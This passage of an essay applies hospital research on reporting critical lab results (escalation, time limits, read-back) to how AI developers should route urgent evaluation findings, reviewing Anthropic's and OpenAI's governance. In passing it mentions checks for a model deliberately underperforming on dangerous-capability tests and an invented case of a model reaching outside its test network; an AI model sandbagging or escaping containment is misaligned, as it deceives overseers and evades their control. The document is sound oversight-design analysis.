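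The handover rule fits AI evaluations well. The person who launches a run is like the ordering clinician, and knows roughly when it will end. In the invented case, whoever started the evaluation went home before 18:00 on Friday and left nobody to read the scores. If that person had had to name a reader before leaving, the three-hour delay might not have happened. Naming a reader would only add a line to the run's settings.

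However, hospitals don't let everyone who can read a result act on it. Under Physicians Insurance's *Safe Practices for Diagnostic Results*, a critical result goes to a care provider, and at Stanford that person must be licensed. A ward clerk can correctly write down a glucose of 6 but can't prescribe glucose, so the clerk would have to find someone who can, leaving the patient's brain short of glucose for longer.

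An AI tester can't tell from a licence which colleague may halt a training job. The developer has to grant that authority in writing, and the people on call have to know they have it. Otherwise the tester might reach an engineer who agrees that the finding is alarming but then spends an hour looking for a vice-president to approve the halt.

### Who gets the first call

A hospital with a clear rule about whom to call can still call the wrong doctor. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues tested a small change at their hospital, which had always called the admitting physician first. The hospital switched to first calling the physician who had most recently written a note in the patient's record, and the researchers compared 301 cases before the change with 201 after it.

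The right provider failed to read the result back within five minutes in 49.5% of cases before the change and 31.3% afterwards. The failure rate at 30 minutes did not change significantly, so the main benefit was speed. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other improvements during the same period, but the change plausibly helped, because the last person to write a note is more likely to be on duty and to know the patient. Failure was also more common when staff made more calls (odds ratio 3.12), probably because the first calls had gone unanswered in those cases, so this doesn't mean that hospitals should give up after one call.

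At an AI developer, the manager named on the project corresponds to the admitting physician, and the engineer who last worked on the model corresponds to whoever wrote the last note in the patient's chart. Calling the engineer first would often be quicker, but the engineer may have no authority to stop anything and may be working towards the release. A developer can instead have the contractor call an on-call person with that authority, who then calls the engineer for facts.

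The company also has to name someone to tell if the first person doesn't act. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of reminders about delayed follow-up in primary care. The researchers first emailed the clinician, then telephoned, and finally told the clinical director. Patients received more timely follow-up and diagnosis, but some clinicians still didn't respond, and the review concluded that the approach needed back-up strategies. Because it was randomised, the trial is better evidence for having a second person than the Houston study is. The two findings are compatible because, in the trial, the clinical director heard only after the clinician had failed to act, whereas the Houston system could alert two clinicians at the same time and leave them to decide who would follow up.

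### Anthropic

These studies suggest asking a developer whether there is one named recipient for urgent findings, with a backup outside working hours, and whether that recipient can stop the work and is independent of the release schedule.

Of the two companies with detailed current documents, Anthropic defines the role more clearly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its safety framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, handles reports that staff have broken it, and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated risk executive, compared with a median of zero among the twelve developers.

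But the policy assigns the officer reports of *noncompliance*, and a model can cross a threshold without anyone having broken a rule. The policy doesn't make the officer the contact for an alarming test score, and it names no deputy and has no out-of-hours arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company does have an emergency alerting and response system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services. That description fits a customer misusing a released model much better than an unreleased model with an alarming test score.

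Anthropic's board hears about most decisions after management has made them. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report, they promptly share it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, capability evaluations and safeguards. None of these steps sets a deadline for reporting a single urgent finding.

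The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that these reports let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Requiring extra approval in that situation makes sense, because a company under pressure can always argue that its competitors would do it anyway.

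### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets out an incident response plan for judging the severity of a safety incident and notifying "appropriate internal teams". It does not name an individual recipient. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. The framework's security programme includes round-the-clock incident response, so a caller at 21:00 on a Friday should be able to reach someone. Most of the framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, so a capability score from an unreleased model might not count as an incident under either plan.

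The authority to stop work is clearer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams, and that the company expects those teams to pause the affected work. Three teams may be too many recipients. With their own rotas, they are better organised than two busy doctors, but each could still wait for another to act unless one leads.

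OpenAI has also made stopping quicker. In November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed helps little if it takes two hours to find someone who may give the order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, so nobody has to be reached first, though someone must still decide when to restart. The same month, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page presents as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

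Larger decisions go through a committee. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As described in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Under such a rule, a tester wouldn't need to persuade anyone to stop a run at the next checkpoint, because developers would have to justify continuing it.

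The people responsible at OpenAI have also changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate leaders now cover biological risk and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that these leaders and the one for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A finding that involves two of these subjects therefore has at least two possible owners, who all report to Jain. The head of safety would be the natural choice if OpenAI wanted to name a single backup.

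Here is how the two companies' published arrangements answer the four questions.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One named recipient? | For breaches of the policy, but not for urgent findings | No, "appropriate internal teams" |
| Backup out of hours? | An emergency system for harmful uses of its services, with no deputy named | Round-the-clock incident response |
| Authority to stop? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Three teams for likely security violations, company leaders for larger decisions |
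| Independent of the release schedule? | Partly, as the officer shares decisions with the chief executive | Partly, as leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation |

Google DeepMind has published less about individual roles. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* left the approval of a response plan to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and named no single recipient or out-of-hours backup. Stelling and colleagues credited four of the twelve developers, not including Google DeepMind, with at least something close to a dedicated risk executive. A council can weigh a difficult threshold decision better than one person can, but an urgent report needs one person to answer it. The council could authorize one of its members to order an immediate pause, then review that decision on the next working day.

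Any of these companies may have an unpublished internal rota, and keeping staff telephone numbers private is sensible. Outsiders need to know only the recipient's role and powers, which a company could publish without giving a name.

### When acting is costly for the recipient

A doctor who receives a dangerous potassium result loses some sleep by treating the patient. Someone at an AI company who acts on a dangerous capability result may lose much more. A pause could delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, give a competitor the lead, and reduce the value of the recipient's own shares. The same person must judge whether the evidence is good enough, and can nearly always find some doubt to use as a reason not to act.

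Competition has already changed one company's commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The company dropped that pledge in 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. That could be true, but a company would also have an interest in believing it. Anthropic (2026) added in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

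Companies do sometimes pause important training because of a dangerous finding. After OpenAI decided that its Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities, it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. But OpenAI had just had a public security breach, so we can't infer much from this case about what a company would do if no one outside knew of the finding.

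The conflict also grows with the cost of the decision. A duty officer can reasonably decide alone to suspend a test run over a weekend, which costs little. Pausing the company's largest training run could be very expensive, and senior people will want to make that decision themselves. So the recipient's independence matters more for the decision to lift a pause than for the initial pause.

### Ways round the recipient

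Developers and lawmakers have three main answers to the conflict. The first is a second reporting line to the board. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Governance also had the widest gap between the best practices among the twelve, which scored 75%, and the median, which was 20%. A developer could close much of that gap by adopting its competitors' practices, without waiting for advances in evaluation science.

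Sending every alert to both the duty officer and the director would recreate the Houston problem. Instead, the duty officer should act on the alerts, and the director should learn what the officer decided, particularly when the decision was to do nothing. The officer then knows that someone with no release date to meet will read the reasons for each decision.

The second answer is an internal channel that bypasses the usual recipient. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. They can choose between recipients, who include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, when the complaint concerns the officer, a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and prompt notice of any that prove correct and involve a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report from retaliation,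 and in March 2026 it published an expanded policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. In September 2026, OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Channels like these help a tester whose manager has ignored a finding for days. They are a poor way to report an urgent finding outside working hours, because an investigator has to read the report first and may be unable to call back an anonymous sender.

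Legal protection is the third answer. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a concern. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities. It also protects reports to a manager, or to another covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so it can apply to an ordinary call to the responsible recipient.

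The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives the board a second, though slow, way to learn of a dangerous finding.

The protection has two gaps that matter for evaluations. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the contractor in the invented case may not be protected. A score of 3 in 10 might also fall short of "specific and substantial danger", at least until someone had examined the transcripts. A developer can fill both gaps by promising in its contracts that nobody will suffer for reporting an urgent finding in good faith, even if it proves to be a false alarm. Contractors especially need that promise, because a company can decline to renew their contracts.

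### The recipient for the Friday-night finding

The developer's safety duty officer for that weekend is the responsible recipient for the orange finding at 21:00. If the duty officer doesn't answer, the contractor calls the backup, who is the head of safety. Neither has a bonus that depends on the release date. The duty line's number is at the top of the evaluation log, where a contractor who has never met either of them will see it.

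The duty officer can suspend the run and block staff and testers from using the model without asking anyone. She calls the engineer who last worked on the evaluation to check the facts, and brings in the security team if the network log is missing or looks odd. The manager in charge of the release is told about the pause but can't reverse it. The head of safety and the chief executive must both agree to lift it. If the duty officer decides against a pause, she sends her written reasons to a named director.

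## Setting time limits for each step

With a time limit for each step, the contractor knows how long to keep ringing the duty officer before trying somebody else, and the developer can find out later which step was slow. Medical guidelines differ on the limit. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* compares three. The international standard for laboratories specifies notice as soon as is relevant, the College of American Pathologists asks for it immediately, and the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute allows one hour.

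### How fast laboratories call

To find out what "immediately" means in practice, Paul Valenstein and his co-authors gathered 3,545 reports of critical results from 121 institutions, according to CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008). The median time to notify someone was 4 minutes from obtaining the result and 56 minutes from taking the sample. The median call took 1.5 minutes or less in the fastest quarter of laboratories and 8 minutes or more in the slowest quarter. They recommended a limit of 15 minutes from result to call.

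Valenstein told Paxton that "vociferous arguing over minutes is ill-advised." For the average specimen, more than 50 minutes pass before the laboratory knows the result, and many patients were presumably ill for some time before sampling. A laboratory that halved its 4-minute call would shorten the 56-minute interval by about 4%. Laboratories that phoned before releasing the result from their computers reached caregivers 11 minutes sooner after collection, on average. They may have differed in other ways, but 11 minutes is more than the median laboratory could save by making the call faster.

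This argument is about typical calls, but a time limit matters most for unusual ones. Staff in the study gave up on a small percentage of calls. Even when the median is 4 minutes, there can be a few results that nobody hears about until morning, like the glucose result in 1969. A 15-minute limit is still useful for those because the caller then knows when to stop waiting and try someone else.

### Trials of automatic alerts

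Several hospitals have tried to speed up the response by having a computer alert the doctor directly. *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation* (Kuperman, Teich and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial at a large academic hospital. A computer checked for 12 dangerous conditions and, for patients in one group, automatically paged the physician on duty. Across 192 alerts, doctors ordered an appropriate treatment after a median of 1.0 hours with the page and 1.6 hours without it.

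The mean times were much longer, at 4.1 and 4.6 hours, so some patients in both groups waited far longer than the typical patient. Paging saved roughly half an hour, but most of the long waits remained. It helped more with conditions outside the laboratory's own criteria for a critical result, probably because nobody would have phoned about those.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Automated Notification and Customer Service Call Centers*, Liebow, Derzon and colleagues report a randomised trial that compared automatic paging with the usual telephone call to the ward for 165 critical values. The median response fell from 39.5 to 16 minutes, but the p-value was 0.33, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in three even if paging made no difference. In *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, a trial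 that ended early, clinicians took a median of 169 minutes to acknowledge an alert in the electronic record and 102 minutes to acknowledge a page. With only 48 alerts, that difference could also be due to chance.

Alerts to doctors' own phones have had mixed results. *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* reports shorter delays for all six kinds of test it covers, though one delay shrank by only eight minutes. In *Push notifications for critical labs results*, Adhyaru, Hilburn and colleagues (2023) describe a three-month pilot in intensive care at a public hospital in Atlanta. Doctors acknowledged 82 of the 1,414 critical results that triggered alerts, or 5.8%. Some doctors were already looking at the patient's record when they dismissed the alert, so an unacknowledged alert didn't always mean a missed result. Other alerts went to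 team members who weren't on call. The laboratory telephoned if nobody acknowledged a result within ten minutes, so the low response rate created some work for the laboratory but left patients no worse off than before.

In their 2012 review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Liebow and colleagues found four usable studies of automatic alerts and five of call centres. Call centres are staffed units that telephone the responsible caregiver and try other people if that fails. At Geisinger, an American health system, a call centre with the equivalent of 21 full-time staff raised the share of results acknowledged within 30 minutes from 50% to 95.5%. At the University of Maryland, the share of calls completed within an hour rose from 76.7% to 95.7%.

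The reviewers recommended call centres and made no recommendation for or against automatic alerts. They estimated that a call centre would deliver a randomly chosen result faster than an ordinary laboratory call about 89% of the time. The figure for automatic alerts was about 62%, where 50% would mean no difference. None of the studies compared the two methods directly, three of the five call-centre studies were unpublished, and some were only before-and-after comparisons.

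Call centres still plausibly have an advantage, because their staff have no laboratory work to return to and can keep trying until somebody answers. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is a desk staffed round the clock. A written procedure can help even without such a desk. After a military training hospital introduced a standard way to page consultants, their average time to call back fell from 55 to 20 minutes, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Emergency Department Length of Stay*.

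### Whether faster notice improves outcomes

Time limits are meant to help patients by getting critical results to doctors sooner. CDC's *Effective practices for the timely and accurate reporting of laboratory testing* calls this benefit an assumption, and there is little direct evidence for it. In Kuperman and colleagues' trial, one group got treatment sooner, but both groups had similar numbers of adverse events.

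*Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2014) studied outpatients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. In 2007 the researchers' hospital in Taipei replaced telephone calls about critical clotting results with automated text messages. They compared about 3,500 patients before the change with 3,800 after it. The rate of clots stayed at 1.6%. The rate of bleeding was 3.1% before and 4.2% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of senior doctors who followed up within a day rose from 24.7% to 46.3%, but junior doctors were no quicker. Under the old system, doctors who lowered a patient's dose did so an average of 11 days after the critical result, so notifying them minutes sooner could make little difference.

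The study at Siriraj Hospital in Thailand recorded what doctors did in the first half hour after a call. For 645 critical potassium results, they started treatment, ordered further tests or did both in about 30% of cases. In another 63% they only monitored the patient, and most of those patients received treatment later. For critical glucose results, 94% of patients were only monitored, but more than a third of these patients got treatment based on a bedside test, so the ward may have learned little from the laboratory's call. The study had no comparison group and did not follow patients' long-term outcomes, so it can't show whether an earlier call would have saved anyone.

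Nobody has shown that faster notice improves outcomes, but the studies were too small to rule it out. If faster notice cut deaths within a day from 4% to 3% of patients with a critical result, that would be a large benefit, but a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Kuperman and colleagues had fewer than 100 alerts in each group.

Doctors don't need a trial to show that some test results require fast action. They know that a brain without glucose suffers damage quickly, and they know how to stop it. AI developers will also have to justify their time limits, like their cut-offs, by explaining how the harm happens.

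### When the clock should start

A developer's promise that testers will report every urgent finding within an hour of noticing it would do little to reduce delays if staff read the transcripts only once a week. A finding that appears at a random moment in the week would wait 3.5 days on average, and up to 7 days, before anyone read it. If reporting then takes the full hour, the average total delay is 85 hours, and cutting the limit to half an hour would save only 30 minutes.

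| How often staff read transcripts | Average wait for a reader | Longest wait | Average total if reporting takes one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84 hours | 168 hours | 85 hours |
| Daily | 12 hours | 24 hours | 13 hours |
| Every four hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

Valenstein's point applies much more strongly here. His laboratories lost about 50 minutes before they knew the result, whereas a developer that reviews results weekly loses days. Reviewing them daily instead saves an average of 72 hours, far more than any change to the reporting limit could.

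Automated monitoring shortens most waits, but the findings it misses can still wait for days. Suppose a monitor immediately flags 90% of urgent findings, and the remaining 10% wait for the weekly review. The median wait drops to almost nothing, but the mean is still 8.4 hours (10% of the 84-hour average wait for a weekly review). Publishing only the median would hide the long delays, so a developer should also report the longest wait or the share of findings that took more than a day.

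The clock should therefore start when the result becomes available, even if nobody has seen it. For an event during a run, it should start when the first sign appears in a log, because the run may go on for hours afterwards. The limit may include time when testers didn't know there was anything to report, but it applies to the developer as a whole, and the developer decides how often people look. The developer can record the time of recognition separately, so that nobody blames a contractor who called within minutes of recognizing the result for a delay that occurred because nobody was on duty.

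*Comprehensive improvements in the emergency laboratory test process based on information technology* describes a laboratory that installed a screen listing specimens within five minutes of their time limit. The screen sounds an alarm when a specimen passes the limit. An evaluation system could similarly start a countdown when a run ends and alert the named reader if the scores are still unopened after an hour. Unlike a monitor that searches for dangerous behaviour, this alarm would require no judgement about content, so it would not produce false alerts about harmless transcripts.

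### Working out a limit from the possible harm

Without outcome data, a developer can work backwards from the earliest time at which harm could start:

*time for noticing and telling = time until harm could start − time to decide − time to carry out the decision*

In the invented case, suppose the developer plans to give the model to its engineers at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the scores became available. The duty officer needs perhaps 24 hours to have the transcripts checked and the task rerun, and blocking access takes an hour. That leaves 38 hours, so somebody would have to tell her by 08:00 on Sunday.

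That answer would be right only if nobody could use the model before Monday. Testers can use it now, and one of them might misuse it or connect it to a system it shouldn't have access to. The limit has to be based on the fastest credible route to harm, even if a slower one looks more likely. The estimates are also rough, and a phone call takes little effort, so a sensible developer would set a much shorter limit than the formula allows. The calculation is most useful for finding limits that are too long.

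If a model is still acting on live systems, harm may already have started, so whoever sees the behaviour should be allowed to stop the run first and telephone afterwards. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 90 actions in the 15 minutes that Valenstein's study allows for a call, and 360 in an hour. If it were stopped in 35 seconds, the time reported for OpenAI's research models, it would take three or four. The 15-minute limit can then apply to the call, which is still urgent because outsiders may need a warning.

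When a model is about to be used internally, the deadline is when staff, or other AI agents working for them, get access. A tester should report within an hour and be able to assume that access will wait for an answer. If the rollout goes ahead unless somebody objects, a missed call means the model goes into use with the finding unresolved. The developer can avoid this by requiring explicit approval for the rollout.

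If a model is months from release, only a few testers can reach it, and it is not running, most capability results can wait until the next working day. But the release date is a poor guide to urgency, because developers start using models internally well before then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, but the company had made a first early version available for internal use on February 24, six weeks earlier. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic recorded with the model involved earlier internal versions. A developer that based its time limits on the release date would have treated findings about those versions as the least urgent.

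A model that is months from release may still be gaining ability every day in training, so a result just below a threshold on Friday could be out of date by Monday. The time limit for such a model should be shorter than the time to the next planned test or training stage.

### Fixed waits before internal use

Some developers now hold a new model back for a set period whatever the tests show. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the cycle of AI models helping to build better models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes such a speed limit among five principles for legislation.

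Amodei has proposed a longer legal waiting period than the one his own company uses. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as suggesting perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to increase it substantially. Anthropic's own period is 14 days, which it calls an experiment. The Straits Times attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models, though Amodei said the period might grow.

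Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. He estimates a delay of about two months for waits of 60 to 90 days. These numbers come from his group's model and are very uncertain. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

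Anthropic designed the 14-day wait to control the pace of research, and it does not require anyone to report a finding. It does give evaluators some time to discover a problem before the model starts improving its successor, but how much time depends on how often people review the results. With a weekly review, a finding from the first day could take up to 7 days to reach a reader, and one from day 10 might not reach a reader until the wait is over. The wait also covers only work on future models, so staff could already be using the model for something else.

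For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. IST describes the review as focused on alignment. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, says a team from several departments ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel, including a check for deliberate underperformance on dangerous capability evaluations and a replay of a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents. If that account is right, the review was a concentrated search for urgent findings, with people ready to read the results. A weekly transcript review would have only a one-in-seven chance of falling within those 24 hours.

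Anthropic's Risk Reports have a slower schedule. The company must update its analysis within 30 days of creating a new internal model, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online commentary on the policy. If that period and the 14-day wait begin on the same day, the model could spend 16 days helping to build its successor before the update is due. That may be acceptable for a considered account of risk, but urgent findings still need their own time limit.

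A developer could make a fixed waiting period more useful by pausing it while any red or orange finding is unresolved. A finding on day 13 would then hold the model back until somebody decided what to do about it. Without this rule, the people checking the finding would have one day left and would know that colleagues were waiting to start work.

### A timetable for the Friday-night finding

In the invented case, testers can already use the model, and staff are due to get it on Monday at 09:00. The developer might set the following time limits for the finding.

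| Step | Limit | Friday-night case |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens the scores | 1 hour after the run ends | Due 19:00, happened at 21:00 |
| The finder checks the transcripts and network log, then calls the duty officer | 15 minutes after opening the scores | 21:15 |
| No answer: the finder calls the head of safety | 10 minutes after the first call | 21:25 |
| No answer: the finder calls the security desk, which blocks access | 10 minutes after the second call | 21:35 |
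| Whoever answered decides whether to keep the model available | 1 hour after the scores were opened | 22:00 |
| The engineer and a second reader finish checking the evidence | The next day | Saturday, 21:00 |
| The head of safety and chief executive decide about internal use | 12 hours before it is due to start | Sunday, 21:00 |

If the contractor can't finish the check in 15 minutes, they call the duty officer anyway and say what is still unknown. If the log shows a connection outside the test network, the contractor stops any run still in progress before calling.

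The ten-minute intervals follow the Atlanta hospital's rule. With 30-minute intervals, if two people failed to answer, an hour would pass before anybody blocked access. If the duty officer and the head of safety each answer within ten minutes 80% of the time, both will fail to answer on about one night in 25. This assumes that their failures are independent, but a telephone outage or a company party could easily affect both.

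The final call therefore has to go to a place that is always staffed. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* describes a similar sequence of calls at a Chinese hospital. For an outpatient, the laboratory first tried the patient or a relative, then the doctor who ordered the test, and finally the hospital's emergency centre, and it recorded every call. In the AI case, the security desk staff have a standing instruction to block access to a model when a tester reports an orange finding and neither of the two named people has answered. They don't need to understand the biology or judge the score. They then keep calling both people every half hour, so the contractor can go home.

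Whenever a decision misses its deadline, access to the model is blocked. The resulting delay gives senior people a reason to answer their phones. If the duty officer answers but has not decided by 22:00, the desk blocks access. If the head of safety and the chief executive have not agreed by Sunday evening, the engineers don't get the model on Monday.

On this timetable, access ends by 22:00, four hours after the scores became available, unless someone with authority decides otherwise. Three of those hours passed before the contractor opened the log. An alarm at 19:00 for unread scores could have brought the deadline forward to 20:00, even if the phone calls took just as long.

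## Confirming that the message was understood and acted on

The duty officer answers at 21:15. She has never worked with this model, she may be somewhere noisy, and she has until 22:00 to decide whether people can keep using it. Hospitals have a simple and fairly reliable way to check that a recipient heard a result correctly, but they have had more trouble making sure that someone then acts on it.

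### Read-back

In a read-back, the caller gives the result, and the recipient writes it down and reads the note aloud. The caller checks what they hear against the result on the screen, then confirms it or corrects the mistake. If there is a correction, the recipient repeats the corrected part. Recipients should read from the note because they might repeat a number correctly from memory but write down a different one.

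Aviation similarly requires pilots to repeat air traffic controllers' instructions. The Joint Commission added read-back to its safety goals for American hospitals in 2004. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the goal allowed the recipient to type the message into a computer instead of writing it down. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes how Baystate Health System in Massachusetts handled read-back. Whoever took the call gave a name or ID number, then read back the patient's name, the test, the value and the units. The technician recorded who had taken the call, when they had taken it, and that they had read the result back.

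*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of read-back at three health care organisations. In 822 calls from the laboratory, read-back exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers corrected. Asking for the read-back and listening to it took 12.8 seconds on average, so staff spent about six minutes for every error they caught. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls, but the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

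One danger is mishearing a number. Dartmouth Medicine gives the example of a trainee nurse who hears "50" milligrams instead of "15" and gives a patient simulator the wrong dose. Another is recording a correct number for the wrong patient, so UR Medicine Labs' *Verbal Results Read-back Verification* (2014) requires anyone who phones for a result to give the patient's full name and a second identifier, such as a date of birth.

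Read-back can't catch a mistake that the caller made before the call. If a technician has opened the wrong patient's record, the recipient will read back the wrong result, and it will match what the technician said. Staff might also have discovered some of the 29 errors later without read-back. But read-back takes 12.8 seconds a call, so it would be worth doing even if it prevented only a few serious mistakes.

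A script seems to help a little. In the College of American Pathologists study, 51.3% of institutions used one, according to CAP Today, and Paxton reported that staff at the others did read-backs slightly less often. Since 96% of all calls included a read-back, a script can't have raised the rate much. It may do more to keep the message complete. Under the format in Relias Media's *Reporting test results requires vigilance*, the caller gives the patient's name, record number, test and result, then says "This is a critical value", which lets a busy nurse know the call isn't routine. The caller then asks the recipient to read the information back.

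Each read-back checks only one conversation. At Baystate, a ward clerk might take the call and tell the nurse, who then told the doctor. If people made mistakes in 3.5% of conversations and nobody corrected them, about 10% of messages would be wrong after three conversations. Baystate tried having the laboratory call the patient's nurse directly, and its director of clinical chemistry said this led to faster treatment. The contractor should likewise speak directly to the duty officer, and she should ask for a read-back when she phones the security desk to have access blocked.

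### Acknowledgement without follow-up

A correct read-back shows that the recipient understood the message, but the recipient may still not act on it. The Joint Commission's *Advancing safety with closed-loop communication of test results* (2019) advises hospitals to make sure every result is "sent, received, acknowledged, and acted upon". It describes a 47-year-old teacher whose mammogram showed a suspicious area. The radiologist who made the follow-up calls had received only the first page of a printed list, and the teacher's name was on the second. Her doctor's office also missed the notification. She had been told that no call meant a normal result, so she didn't ask. A year later she learned that she had stage 3 breast cancer.

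An AI developer takes the same risk if it assumes that an evaluation found nothing because nobody has reported anything. Testers can avoid this by sending a short message when an important evaluation ends, whatever the result. If the message doesn't arrive, somebody knows to look for it.

Some hospitals require doctors to acknowledge every result. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (Li, Paoloni and colleagues, 2020) compares the emergency department of a 450-bed Australian hospital before and after it introduced such a system. Under the new system, senior doctors took turns going through the radiology reports each day, and a report stayed on their list until one of them clicked to acknowledge it. In April 2013, before the change, the researchers found evidence that clinicians had seen 70.6% of the 1,654 reports on discharged patients. In April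 2014, after the change, doctors acknowledged all 1,423.

Two emergency physicians from another hospital reviewed the 157 abnormal reports from 2013 that nobody had acknowledged. They considered 54 clinically significant, and thought 27 of those had a moderate likelihood of leading to illness or injury if missed.

Some of the improvement may be due to better records. In 2013 the researchers had to search discharge summaries and paper notes for signs that someone had read a report, and doctors may have read some without writing anything down. Li and colleagues also say it is unclear whether patients received better care. In the Houston study, clinicians failed to follow up opened alerts almost as often as unopened ones. Li and colleagues discuss having doctors choose from a menu of actions, such as contacting the patient or deciding that nothing more is needed, so that the hospital can review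 what happened next. A developer could similarly require the duty officer to record what she did, or why she did nothing, before she can clear a finding.

*Clinical audit*, a small audit of hospital wards, compared 100 abnormal blood results with the patients' charts. In 34 cases, staff had written the result down and told the medical team, and somebody acted on 32 of these results. The charts showed neither step for the other 66, and somebody acted on only 27 of them. Staff may be more likely to record the results that worry them most, so we can't conclude that better notes would have led to more treatment. The 27 cases also show that people sometimes act without leaving a complete record.

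Sometimes the wrong person receives the alert. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why many positive tests for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer, got no response at the Houston hospital. When the laboratory couldn't identify the doctor who had ordered a test, it entered one of its own staff instead. The software should also have alerted the patient's primary care clinician, but a wrong setting made it alert only the laboratory. More than a third of positive results never reached the primary care clinician.

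Clinicians never saw the alerts for results entered under a laboratory worker's name, so they couldn't have fixed the problem by responding more carefully. Of these results, 29.9% lacked timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the others. After the hospital corrected the setting responsible, the 29.9% fell to 5.4%. None of the patients had a delayed cancer diagnosis, but the researchers could not determine when the error had begun. A developer can look for similar faults by occasionally sending a dummy finding from the evaluation system, including at weekends, and checking that the duty officer's phone rings.

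### What an urgent message must contain

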